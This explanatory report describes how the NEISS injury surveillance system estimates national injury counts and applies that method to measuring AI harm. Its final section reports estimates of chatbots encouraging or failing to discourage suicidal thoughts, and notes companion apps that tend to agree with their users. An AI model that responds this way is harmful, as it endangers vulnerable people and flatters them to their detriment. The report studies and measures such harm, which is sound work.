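# The NEISS injury surveillance system as a model for measuring AI harm

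## How NEISS turns a sample of emergency departments into national estimates

The National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS) is the main source of national figures on product-related injuries in the United States. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency that sets safety rules for household and recreational goods, uses it to estimate how many people go to hospital emergency departments with injuries involving a given product, such as a trampoline or a stepladder. Schroeder (2026), in *Consumer Product-Related Injuries and Deaths in the United States*, estimated the 2024 total at about 15.1 million injuries. That estimate comes from the records of a random sample of hospitals, 77 of which reported in 2024.

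Writers on AI policy are interested in NEISS because public catalogues of AI harm, such as the AI Incident Database, consist mainly of events that journalists happened to cover, and nobody can estimate a national total from such a collection. NEISS uses a probability sample, in which every unit has a known, non-zero chance of selection, so analysts can scale the results up to the whole population and estimate the sampling error.

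### Origin and redesigns

Schroeder and Ault (2001) date the first NEISS design to the last two months of 1970 in *The NEISS Sample (Design and Implementation) from 1979 to 1996*. The designers picked 119 hospitals to represent all general hospitals with emergency departments in the 48 contiguous states. The Food and Drug Administration began to recruit and equip hospitals in May 1971. The CPSC took over the system when it opened in July 1973 and has run it ever since.

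Since a redesign in October 1978, the CPSC has grouped hospitals by their number of emergency visits and drawn a random sample from each group. The redesign called for 130 hospitals, but money was short and the CPSC put only 74 in place. Budget cuts and hospital closures had reduced the number to 62 by early 1989, and it rose to 91 in 1991. In late 1994 the CPSC decided to add a supplement of children's hospitals, at first only as a source of cases to investigate. In 1997 it updated the sample to about 100 hospitals, with a separate group for children's hospitals.

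That sample served for more than twenty years. In 2019 the CPSC hired the statistical firm Westat to assess it, and after Westat recommended a redesign, the CPSC drew the present sample in 2021. The sampling method kept as many of the old hospitals as possible because they already had contracts and quality checks in place, according to CPSC's *Supporting Statement for Collection of Information*. Recruitment was slow, and the CPSC first used the new sample for its 2024 estimates. It collected data from both samples throughout 2024, with 69 hospitals in common, and used the comparison to recalculate earlier figures so that users would not mistake the change of hospitals for a change in injuries. The CPSC now intends to replace hand coding with NEISS-R, a remodeled system based on electronic transfer of hospital records that it announced in July 2026 (CPSC, 2026), but the estimates described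 here come from people reading records.

### One injury, from the visit to the database

CPSC's *NEISS Coding Manual* (2020) includes the case of a 31-year-old woman who trips on a toy truck in her son's bedroom. She goes to an emergency department with a swollen toe, and a staff member asks how it happened and writes the answer in her medical record. CPSC does not interview her at this stage. The emergency department is a collection point, which in this report means a place where harmed people meet an institution that keeps records. NEISS uses records that the hospital would have kept anyway.

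Within a few days, a NEISS coder opens the record. The coder is a hospital employee or a contractor. CPSC's *Coding Options* mentions one or two days of paid training and a yearly visit from a CPSC representative, who re-checks some of the records. Coders must review every visit that produced a record, including those of people who left before anyone saw them, and may not skip dates or pick out likely patients. The CPSC estimates in its supporting statement that reviewing a record takes about 30 seconds and coding a reportable case takes about two minutes.

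If the visit meets the reporting rules, the coder assigns a product code from an alphabetical list of hundreds of products and activities. Walk-behind and riding lawn mowers, for example, have different codes, according to CPSC's *NEISS Frequently Asked Questions*. The coder can list up to three products per case. The coder also enters the patient's age and sex, the diagnosis, the injured body part, where the accident happened and whether the hospital admitted the patient or sent them home.

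The coder then writes a narrative of up to 400 characters. For the woman with the toe, it reads "31YOF tripped on toy truck in son's bedroom last night, toe is swollen", followed by the clinician's diagnosis of a sprain. Coders copy the clinicians' wording, add a brand name if the record has one, and leave out names and addresses. Researchers can search the narratives for details that have no code. CPSC's *National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS)* describes how a researcher could estimate how many people were hurt while eating on a bicycle. Eating has no code, but the researcher can search the narratives of bicycle cases for the word. The same kind of search can find a new kind of product before it has a code.

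Software on the coder's laptop rejects impossible entries, such as a concussion of the foot. The coder then sends the case to the CPSC over an encrypted connection, and a second program checks it before it enters the permanent database. Analysts screen new cases there for hazards they have not seen before. In 2023, half of the records reached the CPSC within seven days of treatment, and 90 percent within 52 days.

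Emergency records rarely show why an accident happened, so the CPSC selects about 7,000 hospital cases a year to investigate by telephone, online or in person. Its investigators reach about 1,025 of these patients or their relatives and complete about 750 investigations. The national estimates do not depend on this follow-up.

For 2025 the CPSC expected coders to review about 4.5 million records and report 1.15 million cases, 450,000 of them involving consumer products. It estimated that this would cost the government about $9.4 million a year, or roughly two dollars per record reviewed. That total includes $6.9 million in payments to hospitals and contractors.

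### Which injuries count

A case definition is the written rule that decides whether an event counts. In the 2020 manual, the NEISS definition mainly covers unintentional injuries, fatal or not, that happened outside work and are associated with a consumer product or recreational activity under the CPSC's jurisdiction. An event can count even if the doctor finds no injury, as when a child is examined after falling down the stairs. The definition also includes illnesses and allergic reactions whose onset is linked to a product or sport, such as a rash after using a new detergent or an asthma attack that starts during a basketball game. House fires count even when no product is known, and so does every poisoning of a child under five.

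Coders leave out injuries that involve no product, such as a fall to the ground or a blow from a rock. They also leave out injuries that involve only products outside the agency's jurisdiction, such as cars, motorcycles, boats, food, illegal drugs and medical devices. A cut from glass of unknown origin does not count, because there is no product to code. Coders exclude injuries at work and most deliberate injuries, but they include assaults and suicide attempts when everyone involved is 12 or younger, and a special study covers all firearm injuries. They ignore transfers from other US hospitals and repeat visits for the same event to avoid counting an injury twice.

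Many of these boundaries follow the CPSC's legal remit and have little to do with how badly anyone was hurt. A cyclist knocked down by a car is a NEISS case because bicycles fall within that remit, but a child hurt in a booster seat when another car rear-ends the family car is not.

The definition also uses the word "associated", so the coder has to establish that a product was involved in the event, but not whether it caused the event. A fall on the stairs is coded under stairs whether the step was rotten, the patient was drunk or the light was off. This makes the rule quick to apply and helps coders in different hospitals apply it consistently. However, it also means that the roughly three million injuries recorded under stairs, ramps, landings and floors for 2024 do not show how many of those structures were defective.

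### The sample and the weights

The CPSC drew the current NEISS sample from a 2020 list of hospitals, called the sampling frame, that it bought from the American Hospital Association. The list contained 4,723 eligible hospital emergency departments, with a total of 155.7 million visits. The CPSC sorted the hospitals into five groups, or strata, four by annual emergency visits and one for children's hospitals, and selected 100 hospitals. The statistical part of CPSC's *Supporting Statement for Collection of Information* gives the numbers for each stratum. The basic weights in the last column are calculated from these numbers.

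| Stratum | Emergency visits a year | Hospitals on the frame | Hospitals selected | Basic weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 to 33,280 | 2,984 | 43 | 69.4 |
| Medium | 33,281 to 56,995 | 860 | 26 | 33.1 |
| Large | 56,996 to 92,195 | 528 | 12 | 44.0 |
| Very large | 92,196 or more | 286 | 11 | 26.0 |
| Children's | any number | 65 | 8 | 8.1 |
| Total | | 4,723 | 100 | |

A random draw of 100 hospitals from the whole list would have included, on average, about six very large hospitals and one or two children's hospitals. Because a very large hospital treats many times more patients than a small one, the national estimate would have varied widely depending on which hospitals were drawn. Drawing separately from each group guarantees that group its share of the sample. The CPSC also arranges the list by location to spread the sample across the country.

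A hospital's basic weight is the inverse of its chance of selection. If the CPSC selects n of the N hospitals in a stratum, each has a chance of n/N and a weight of N/n. A small hospital had a chance of 43 in 2,984, or 1.4 percent, so each case it reports represents 2,984/43, or about 69.4, cases nationwide. The toe sprain would count as 69.4 injuries if the woman had gone to a small hospital and as 26 if she had gone to a very large one.

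A national estimate is the sum of the weights of all sampled cases of a given kind. Suppose that in one year coders find six injuries from some rare product, three of them in small hospitals, two in very large ones and one in a children's hospital. The calculation is

3 × 69.4 + 2 × 26 + 1 × 8.1 ≈ 268 injuries.

The example is illustrative because it uses the basic weights without the adjustments that the CPSC makes before publishing. Small hospitals supplied half of the six cases but more than three quarters of the estimate, which shows why the agency warns users against comparing raw case counts.

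Each month, the CPSC adjusts for hospitals that do not report by setting their weights to zero and raising the weights of the reporting hospitals in the same stratum. Schroeder and Ault give the example of October 1979, when only 25 of the 38 small hospitals then in the sample took part. The CPSC multiplied their basic weight of 102.1 by 38/25, which brought it to 155.3. This correction assumes that the missing hospitals saw much the same injuries as the ones that reported. When a hospital drops out, the CPSC also looks for a replacement, starting with the nearest hospital in the same stratum.

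The other adjustment keeps an ageing sample in line with a changing country. Hospitals open, close and merge, and patient numbers shift. The CPSC therefore buys an updated hospital list every year or so and compares the true total of emergency visits with the total that its weighted sample implies. If, say, the list showed 80 million visits to small and medium hospitals and the sample implied 76 million, the CPSC would raise the weights in both strata by a factor of 80/76, or about 5 percent. The final weight is the product of the three parts:

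final weight = (N/n) × (n′/r) × R

Here n′ is the number of sampled hospitals in the stratum that remain in scope, r is the number that reported that month, and R is the correction for changes in the hospital population.

### How certain an estimate is

Another random draw would have picked other hospitals and given a somewhat different total. The standard error measures how far such totals would typically spread. Statisticians can estimate it from the sample itself because the CPSC chose which hospitals to approach at random, with known probabilities. The standard error is larger when hospitals in the same stratum report very different numbers of ladder injuries, because the total then depends more on which of them were picked. No one can estimate a standard error this way for a collection of news stories, because no one knows what chance a given event had of getting into the news.

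The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard error divided by the estimate. On its page explaining the estimates, the CPSC gives the example of an estimate of 100,000 with a CV of 0.09. The 95 percent confidence interval is 100,000 ± 1.96 × 100,000 × 0.09, or 82,360 to 117,640.

The same page sets out when the CPSC considers an estimate unstable and potentially unreliable. One of three conditions is enough:

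- the estimate is below 1,200 injuries
- it comes from fewer than 20 cases
- the CV is above 33 percent

The public query tool returns no figure for such estimates. The rare product in the example above, with six cases and an estimated 268 injuries, would fail on both the number of cases and the size of the estimate.

A large number of cases does not guarantee a precise estimate. In its highlights for 2024, the CPSC lists 1,470 sampled golf injuries with a CV of 0.21, and 1,457 sampled injuries from power workshop saws with a CV of only 0.08. This is probably because golf injuries cluster in certain places while people use workshop saws everywhere, so the golf estimate depends more on which hospitals are in the sample. NEISS samples hospitals rather than individual patients, and thousands of patients from a few dozen hospitals provide less information than the same number picked independently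 across the country. Estimates of any harm concentrated in a few places would have the same problem.

Trampolines are a more typical entry in the same highlights. Coders recorded 3,910 trampoline injuries in 2024, and their weights add up to a national estimate of 118,179, so each case represented about 30 injuries on average. The CV was 0.10, which gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 95,000 to 141,000. The CPSC divides the estimate by the resident population, about 337 million, and multiplies by 100,000 to get a rate of 35.1 injuries per 100,000 people. The rate was 176.2 for children aged 5 to 14 and 0.4 for people aged 65 and over. These rates count everyone in the population, including people who have never been on a trampoline. NEISS does not collect data on exposure, meaning the amount of use during which a harm could occur, so it cannot provide the risk per hour of jumping.

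### The All Injury Program

For its first decades, NEISS mostly served the CPSC's work on product safety. In 2000, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) agreed with the CPSC to record every kind of injury at a subset of NEISS hospitals. According to CDC's *About Nonfatal Injury Data*, the NEISS All Injury Program began on July 1 of that year and covered nonfatal injuries and poisonings whether or not a consumer product was involved. This added road crashes, falls on open ground, assaults and self-harm. The program had 56 hospitals in 2021 and 79 in 2022.

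The method changed little. Coders reviewed the same emergency records but kept more of them. They coded everything except the cause of the injury, which specialists at CPSC headquarters assigned from the narrative. The specialists distinguished the underlying cause, which starts the chain of events, from the direct cause, which does the physical damage. If a toddler trips and hits her forehead on a coffee table, the underlying cause is the fall and the direct cause is hitting the table. The CDC published its figures by underlying cause, reasoning that prevention has to start there.

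The hospitals could also take on special studies with extra questions. For 2025 the CPSC expected about 700,000 cases for the program, including 82,000 adverse drug events and 60,000 assaults, on top of its own 450,000. It expected each case in a special study to take an additional 90 seconds to two minutes to code. A second agency with a different mandate could thus get national estimates without building its own network. This is good evidence that a sample of collection points can be used to count cases outside the definition it was designed for.

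The definition still covered only bodily injuries. It excluded visits where the main diagnosis was an illness or the only harm was psychological, such as anxiety or depression. The program also had too few hospitals for some of its new subjects. Firearm injuries have distinct geographic patterns, and the CDC advised against using the program's data to estimate how common they are, for much the same reason that golf injuries have a high CV.

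The program has since stopped. Hospitals and data contractors learned from an April 11, 2025 email that it was ending because of staff and budget cuts at the CDC's injury center (Carrier Management, 2025). The outlet's source expected this to reduce NEISS's total data collection by 20 to 65 percent. As of late July 2026, the CDC had still not restarted the program, according to KFF Health News' *Trump Administration Demands Hospitals Share Emergency Room Records* (2026). The wider case definition had worked for almost 25 years in the CPSC's hospitals, but it depended on another agency's staff and budget.

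## What NEISS estimates miss or get wrong

The margin of error that the CPSC publishes with an estimate covers only the random variation from sampling some hospitals and not others. An estimate with a narrow margin can still mislead if readers assume a product was at fault because it was involved in an injury, if coders enter the wrong product, or if injured people never reach a participating emergency department. The margin is very wide when a few hospitals treat most of the cases.

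### Involvement and fault

NEISS estimates count injuries "associated with, although not necessarily caused by" consumer products, according to the CPSC Office of Inspector General's *Review of National Electronic Injury Surveillance System Data* (2020).

*Micromobility Products-Related Deaths, Injuries, and Hazard Patterns* (Tark, 2026) estimates that US emergency departments treated 59,200 e-bike injuries in 2024. Follow-up interviews suggest that about 24 percent involved a motor vehicle and 10 percent happened when it was dark or hard to see. Many of these injuries would have happened even if every e-bike had worked perfectly.

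The CPSC learns how products fail by investigating incidents it hears about from consumers, news stories, state authorities and manufacturers. For 2017 to 2024, it completed 531 investigations involving e-scooters, e-bikes and hoverboards. Fire was the hazard in 367 of them and brakes in 45. These proportions don't show how people usually get hurt. The CPSC knows of 533 deaths involving the same products over the same years, of which 312 were from motor vehicle accidents and 45 from fires. People are probably more likely to report a battery that explodes than a fall at a curb, and CPSC staff treat the incident reports as anecdotal. The agency therefore has an estimate of how many people are injured and a separate list of ways products fail, but neither shows what share of injuries defects caused.

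### Wrong product codes

Coders depend on what the clinician wrote, which may be only "scooter" or "bike". The CPSC has changed its product codes to deal with this. In 2020 it replaced two scooter codes with four, including one for scooters of unspecified type, and in 2024 it added a separate code for e-bikes. It also asked patients what they had been riding.

The CPSC calls such telephone or online interviews follow-back investigations. The online questionnaire for the 2024 e-scooter study took 10 to 15 minutes, and the CPSC preferred a parent or guardian to answer for anyone under 16. After confirming the date and the hospital, patients said whether the scooter had a motor, what powered it, whether it had handles for steering and whether it needed a license. The CPSC could then work out the type without relying on what the patient called it. It later asked about the accident, the brand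 and the rider's safety equipment, and requested a photograph if possible.

The CPSC selected 2,451 e-scooter cases from 2024 and completed 225 investigations. It also selected 2,010 e-bike cases and completed 435 investigations. The table compares the product coders chose with the product patients described. It leaves out 23 completed investigations that had other product codes.

| Product as coded | Completed investigations | Verified as e-scooter or e-bike | Verified as another listed type | Other or unknown |
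|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered scooter | 191 | 157 | 19 | 15 |
| Scooter, unspecified | 31 | 16 | 14 | 1 |
| E-bike | 37 | 35 | 2 | 0 |
| Bicycle | 378 | 53 | 292 | 33 |

When coders chose the e-bike code, they were nearly always right, but they put 53 of the 88 verified e-bikes (60 percent) under ordinary bicycles. Although only 14 percent of the cases in the bicycle category were e-bikes, that category is so large that these outnumbered the correctly coded e-bikes. A new product that resembles a common one is likely to have this problem. The powered-scooter code had the opposite problem, since at least 10 percent of its cases involved something else, such as a kick scooter or a mobility scooter.

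The percentages from the CPSC's follow-up interviews on e-scooter and bicycle injuries are shares of the people who answered, not national estimates. The CPSC completed interviews for only 9 percent of the selected scooter cases and 22 percent of the bicycle cases, because some records had no contact details and some patients could not be reached or refused. To compensate, the CPSC used raking, which repeatedly adjusts the weights of completed cases until their totals by sex, age group and hospital size match those of all the selected cases. Raking cannot correct for other differences between the patients who took part and those who didn't. For instance, if riders who had been looking at their phones were less willing to take part, the estimate that distraction played a role in 11 percent of e-scooter injuries is too low.

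The CPSC added the 53 misplaced e-bike cases to its 2024 estimate, weighted to account for the response rate. Tark lists no similar correction for earlier years. The estimate rose 57 percent, from 37,600 in 2023 to 59,200 in 2024, and the new code and the added cases may account for some of the rise. The rise is not among the year-to-year changes that Tark found statistically significant.

For the Inspector General's review of data entry quality, the accounting firm Kearney & Company examined about 4.6 million records from July 2013 to July 2019. The CPSC's own checks had found errors in 325,000 of them, or 7 percent. The error rate was 3.4 percent in fiscal year 2013 and 12.4 percent in fiscal year 2019, although the data covered only part of each year. Coders' contracts allowed an error rate of up to 5 percent and a delay of up to five days between treatment and reporting, but the average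 delay was about two weeks in every year.

Kearney also found 3.1 million records with errors that the CPSC had not identified, mostly blank dates of birth. A record with no date of birth still includes the patient's age, but the age is less reliable because there is no date to check it against. This matters most for children's products. The 7 percent consists of errors that the checks caught, which the CPSC took 8 to 12 days on average to correct. Neither figure measures how often the product code is wrong.

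Coders were trained to enter a knife as the product if a record stated that someone had stabbed the patient, even when the record did not mention a knife. An analyst counting knife injuries could not tell the recorded knives from the assumed ones. Kearney recommended training coders not to make such assumptions and adding codes for missing information. CPSC management generally agreed with the findings but said it already had significant means of ensuring good data.

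### Cases concentrated in a few hospitals

The All Injury Program could not produce reliable estimates of nonfatal shootings. The reason is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose that the 11 very large hospitals in the sample treat 800 gunshot patients in a year. One of them serves a city with a lot of gun violence and treats 400, and the other ten treat 40 each. With a weight of 26, the estimate for all very large hospitals is

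26 × (400 + 10 × 40) = 20,800 injuries.

Half of that estimate comes from a single hospital. If the sample had included another ordinary hospital instead, the estimate would have been 26 × 440 = 11,440. With two such outlying hospitals, it would have been 30,160. The coefficient of variation (CV) is around 0.45, well above the CPSC's limit of 0.33, and collecting more cases from the same hospitals would barely reduce it.

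Trends can also be misleading, because adding or losing one hospital with many gunshot patients could look like a change in national violence. The CDC advises against relying on these estimates, but it still displays them for years when the coefficient of variation is below 30 percent, and warns that their confidence intervals are wide. For trends, it refers readers to two other systems, one based on emergency department surveillance and the other on hospital records of care and costs. It also says that no current system comprehensively measures all nonfatal firearm injuries in the country.

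The 2024 estimate for e-scooter injuries is less precise than the one for hoverboard injuries, even though it is based on more cases. Its coefficient of variation (CV) is 0.29 with 1,869 cases, compared with 0.12 for hoverboards with 324 cases. E-scooter injuries, like golf injuries, probably cluster in certain places, while children ride hoverboards at home all over the country. The e-scooter estimate is 79,300 injuries, with a 95 percent interval from about 34,000 to 124,000.

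For e-bikes, the coefficients of variation were too high for the CPSC to publish an estimate for any single year from 2017 to 2021, so it combined the five years into an average of 6,300 injuries a year. Combining years makes an estimate more stable, but it hides the early growth of a new hazard, which is when regulators most need to see it.

### Injuries outside the sample

NEISS counts only injuries that bring someone to an emergency department. It misses people who go to an urgent care clinic, see a family doctor, or treat themselves at home. If patients with minor injuries moved from emergency departments to clinics, the estimates would fall even if just as many people got hurt.

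NEISS also misses many deaths, because a person who dies at the scene may never reach an emergency department. To count e-scooter and e-bike deaths, the CPSC relies largely on death certificates, medical examiners and news reports. Death certificates can take up to two years to arrive. Tark added 25 deaths for years that the previous annual report had covered, and expects the recent totals to change again.

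Hospital participation is another weakness. The CPSC said in July 2026 that NEISS used records from roughly 70 of more than 5,000 emergency departments and had no hospitals in 14 states. The missing states do not by themselves bias a national estimate. A random sample of 100 hospitals will usually miss some small states, and similar hospitals elsewhere represent them. But the CPSC could miss a hazard that exists only in those states.

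Hospitals' refusals to take part are a more serious problem for the national estimates. The CPSC selected 100 hospitals, but roughly 30 of those places were empty. The larger the gap, the more the estimates depend on the assumption that the missing hospitals see injuries similar to those at hospitals that take part. Having to read and code records by hand has kept hospitals from joining, according to the American Hospital Association's *Consumer Product Safety Commission Agenda and Priorities FY 2027 and/or 2028* (2026).

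### The case for NEISS-R and the privacy dispute

A two-week reporting delay matters when a new toy is injuring children, and a system with about 70 hospitals may record only one or two cases of a rare injury in a year. The CPSC plans to address both problems with NEISS-R, which it expects to be fully in effect by the beginning of 2027. The agency plans to include hospitals in all 50 states and says that faster reporting will help it spot rare and new hazards sooner and issue earlier warnings and recalls.

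Route Fifty's *Trump administration softens demand for hospitals to share emergency room medical records* (2026) describes a process in which hospitals would send electronic records to a contractor, KONZA Health. KONZA would screen them for a wide range of injuries, pick out those linked to consumer products and pass on what the CPSC needs. The CPSC would then use AI to check the data and look for patterns. KONZA's contract is worth up to $15.9 million over five years, or about $3.2 million a year, according to KFF Health News. The present system costs about $9.4 million a year, but the contract is unlikely to be the only cost of NEISS-R.

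Automation should reduce typing errors and delays, but it cannot recover details that nobody recorded. If a nurse writes "bike" for an e-bike, the record still won't show that it was an e-bike. Such omissions could become more common, because hospital staff may no longer receive training in which details matter to the CPSC.

The dispute is mainly about the records hospitals would hand over. KFF Health News obtained emails in which a CPSC official insisted that hospitals send KONZA identifiable information on all emergency patients, including names, addresses and diagnoses. KONZA told hospitals that participation was mandatory. Its list of more than 10,000 conditions included vaccine reactions and contact with stingrays. Until then, the NEISS manual had instructed hospitals to leave out names, birthdates and addresses. The CPSC had asked for identifying details only for follow-back investigations,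 which it had carried out in fewer than 1 percent of cases.

The American Hospital Association sees benefits in automation, including less work for hospitals and possibly a larger sample. On August 12, it asked the CPSC to keep participation voluntary, collect only the minimum data necessary and hold a public comment period. Consumer Reports' *Product Injury Data Should Be Modernized* also supports a modern system, but it opposes collecting identifiable records and calls on the CPSC to publish KONZA's contract. In *Modernization or Misstep?*, written for the Consumer Federation of America, Griffin (2026) argues that the agency is alienating the hospitals it depends on.

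Later in August, the CPSC's acting chairman, Peter Feldman, told reporters that NEISS-R would remain voluntary. The agency said that the slides telling hospitals otherwise contained "several basic factual and substantive errors". Feldman said that KONZA would keep contact details in a separate dataset for up to six months, only for the rare cases that the CPSC wants to investigate in depth. He denied that the agency would collect data on stingrays. He defended screening for vaccine reactions by pointing out that the CPSC regulates child-resistant drug packaging, but that is a better reason to track medicines swallowed by children than to track vaccine reactions.

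Follow-back investigations are a weak reason to collect contact details for every emergency patient in advance. The CPSC needs the details for these investigations, without which it would not have discovered how many e-bikes its coders had missed. But it investigates few cases, and under the old system it could request the details after choosing one.

The reply did not satisfy a group of Democratic senators and representatives, who demanded on September 3 that the CPSC suspend the program. They pointed out that KONZA's draft contract promised to delete identifiable records after 30 days, not six months (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They also argued that federal law requires public notice and comment before an agency collects information from ten or more organizations, and noted that the CPSC had removed from its website an earlier suggestion that hospitals which refused could be breaking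 federal rules against "information blocking".

On September 8, a CPSC spokesperson said only that the agency had received the letter and would respond directly (Seitz, Rosenfeld and Tahir, 2026, *Democrats Demand Trump Administration Halt Collection of Patients' ER Records*). Feldman had not committed to a comment period, and the agency had declined to say how many hospitals had joined.

### Whether NEISS-R keeps a probability sample

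In mid-2026, the CPSC's *NEISS* web page named KONZA as the data collector and still described the system as a nationally representative probability sample. In its July announcement, the CPSC promised a "more geographically balanced sample" but did not explain how it would choose the hospitals.

The CPSC could cover a wider area and still select hospitals at random by drawing them within each state and using weights to correct for the extra hospitals drawn from small states. It could also keep the hospitals it drew in 2021 and change only how it receives their records. Either way, it could still calculate a standard error.

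However, the agency told Route Fifty that NEISS-R would work only with hospitals connected to TEFCA, a federal network for exchanging health records. Hospitals outside the network would have no chance of selection, so the sample would represent connected hospitals at best. Scaling it up to the country would mean assuming that unconnected hospitals treat the same mix of injuries. If the CPSC also filled in states without a participating hospital by taking whichever hospitals were willing to join, it would not know any hospital's chance of selection.

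This would matter less for early warning, because a few cases from anywhere can reveal a dangerous product. NEISS-R could therefore become better at finding new hazards and worse at estimating how many people they injure.

Users will also need to know whether a change in the figures comes from the new method. A year of overlap between human coders and KONZA's software, like the one between the two hospital samples in 2024, would show how much their results differ. But it would require hospitals to keep paying their coders. KFF Health News reported that Mary Greeley Medical Center in Iowa, a longtime NEISS hospital that signed up with KONZA in April, has since learned that its NEISS funding is "no longer available" and is reconsidering whether to take part.

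## Why counts of AI incidents are not rates, and what has been proposed

Nobody knows how likely an event is to enter the public records of AI harm, and NEISS-R may acquire the same weakness. The best known of these records is the AI Incident Database (AIID). Anyone can submit a news story, and editors group the stories about one event into a single incident. In October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents based on 5,300 reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a similar catalogue, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which also relies on news.

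Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, name three factors behind any such count: how often harm occurs per use, how much people use the systems (the exposure), and how likely a harmful event is to reach the database. In simplified form,

reports = exposure × harms per use × share of harms reported.

Here is an invented example for a chatbot:

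| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 million | 200 million |
| Harms per million conversations | 20 | 10 |
| Total harms | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Share reported | 1% | 2% |
| Reports | 20 | 40 |

The number of reports doubles, although each conversation is half as risky and total harm stays the same. Someone who sees only the report count in the last row cannot tell this apart from a year in which the risk doubled while use and the share of harms reported held steady.

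NEISS addresses only the reporting factor, and only for injuries that reach an emergency department. Even a perfect AI equivalent would need usage figures from another source to produce a rate per use.

People want to know the trend anyway. In 2026 a post on the AIID's blog said deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian described the post in a headline as a study that had found such fraud "on an industrial scale".

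### A test on self-driving cars

California offers a rare chance to check news-based counts against mandatory reports. Every company that tests self-driving cars on the state's public roads must report each collision to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, and its total autonomous miles once a year. Abraham and colleagues treated the DMV record as the closest thing to the truth and examined whether an analyst would have reached the same conclusions from the 75 self-driving incidents in the AIID, dated from July 2014 to February 2025.

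The researchers borrowed from epidemiology the idea of sorting a hazard into phases that call for different policy responses. A hazard may have no recorded cases, be rare, or be expanding rapidly. It may then become endemic, persisting at a steady level with or without effective safeguards. In the best outcome, safeguards make it rare again. The researchers wrote rules that assign each month to one of these six phases based on the number of incidents and whether it is rising. They applied the rules separately to both records for January 2019 to February 2025.

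The two records put a month in the same phase only 15.3 percent of the time. Given how often each phase came up, chance alone would have produced 9.7 percent. Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. By this measure, the news-based record was almost useless for telling which phase the DMV record was in.

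More than half of the months could not have matched, because the AIID had no incidents in 54 percent of them and no month in the DMV record fell into the phase for no recorded cases. The two records also cover somewhat different events, since the AIID includes crashes in other states and crashes of Teslas under a driver's supervision. The paper also counts 85 months in a period that spans only 74, so its exact figures are in some doubt. But in a simpler comparison that doesn't depend on phases, the monthly counts were also only weakly correlated, at 0.12. Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for slow reporting, raised the correlation to 0.20 at most, which was not statistically significant.

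The researchers then read the AIID incidents instead of running statistics on them. They left out Teslas and incidents outside California, and found three turning points: Waymo's first incident in the state in February 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal in October 2023. They judged that this recovered two of the shifts in the DMV record that matter most for policy.

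That result is better than the statistical one, but the test was not blind, because the readers knew the industry's history and had already analyzed the DMV data. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so changes in incident counts mostly reflect changes in miles driven. They acknowledge that the method therefore detects changes in how widely the cars operate but not changes in safety, which a safety regulator would most want to know about.

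Calculating an incident rate requires the mileage reports. From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents was flat, while incidents per million autonomous miles fell. The fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so the data are also compatible with no change in risk.

Most AI harms have no measure of exposure equivalent to mileage. In a second case study, on deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues measured exposure by the number of stars that eight deepfake tools had received from users of the code-sharing site GitHub. After adjusting for stars and Google searches, they dated the main jump in deepfake incidents to March 2022, whereas the raw counts surged in 2023. However, stars measure a tool's popularity with programmers, and one person can use a tool to make thousands of fakes. The paper therefore treats the result as a pattern in reporting, not a measure of risk.

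### Chatbots and suicide: more harm at a lower rate

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) tries to estimate a rate for a harm that no authority records. It covers conversations in which people in the United States seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The rate is the share of these conversations in which the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them, whether or not the person comes to harm afterwards.

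The table gives their estimates. The percentages come from dividing the totals, and the last row shows how many matching incidents a language model found in the AIID.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with harmful responses | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |
| Matching AIID incidents | 2 | 12 |

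Estimated total harm rose by about two thirds while the number of conversations tripled, so the rate of harm per conversation fell by almost half. The AI Incident Database (AIID) count rose sixfold over the same period. If the estimates are right, anyone who used that count to measure how dangerous chatbots are would have wrongly concluded that conversations with them had become more dangerous.

These estimates depend on several assumptions. The researchers first estimated that about 34 million people in the United States used a chatbot in a given week in January 2024, and 243 million in December 2025. They based this on ChatGPT's published user numbers, its share of web traffic to AI services, and the share of its users who live in the United States, and they filled in missing months by linear interpolation.

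Next, they multiplied the number of weekly users by 0.15 percent. OpenAI said in October 2025 that about this share of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this percentage to every chatbot and to both years, counting one conversation per user per week.

Finally, they multiplied the result by the share of responses rated as undesired in OpenAI's own tests. They took this share to be roughly 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October, after two updates to ChatGPT's default model.

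An error in the 0.15 percent figure would change the totals but not the rates, provided the true share stayed constant. If the true share were 0.3 percent in both years, both the total number of conversations and the number of harmful ones would double, but the harmful share would still be 60 percent in 2024 and 33 percent in 2025. The fall in the rate comes entirely from OpenAI's test results, so those results matter more than the 0.15 percent figure.

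There are several reasons to be careful with these estimates. The 60 percent for 2024 is an assumption rather than a measurement made that year, and OpenAI published no results for models older than GPT-4o. The tests used "challenging" conversations, so the true share of bad responses in ordinary ones was probably lower. The calculation also assumes that other companies' chatbots performed as well as ChatGPT and improved at the same time. This assumption affected the 2025 estimate more, because OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80 percent to around 60 percent over the two years. It is especially doubtful for companion apps such as Character.AI, which are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users.

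Annual totals also don't show changes within 2025. Using the researchers' inputs, there were about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024 (34 million × 0.15% × 60%) and about 29,000 a week in December 2025 (243 million × 0.15% × 8%). The total for 2025 was much higher than for 2024, but by the end of 2025 the weekly number had dropped back to roughly its January 2024 level.

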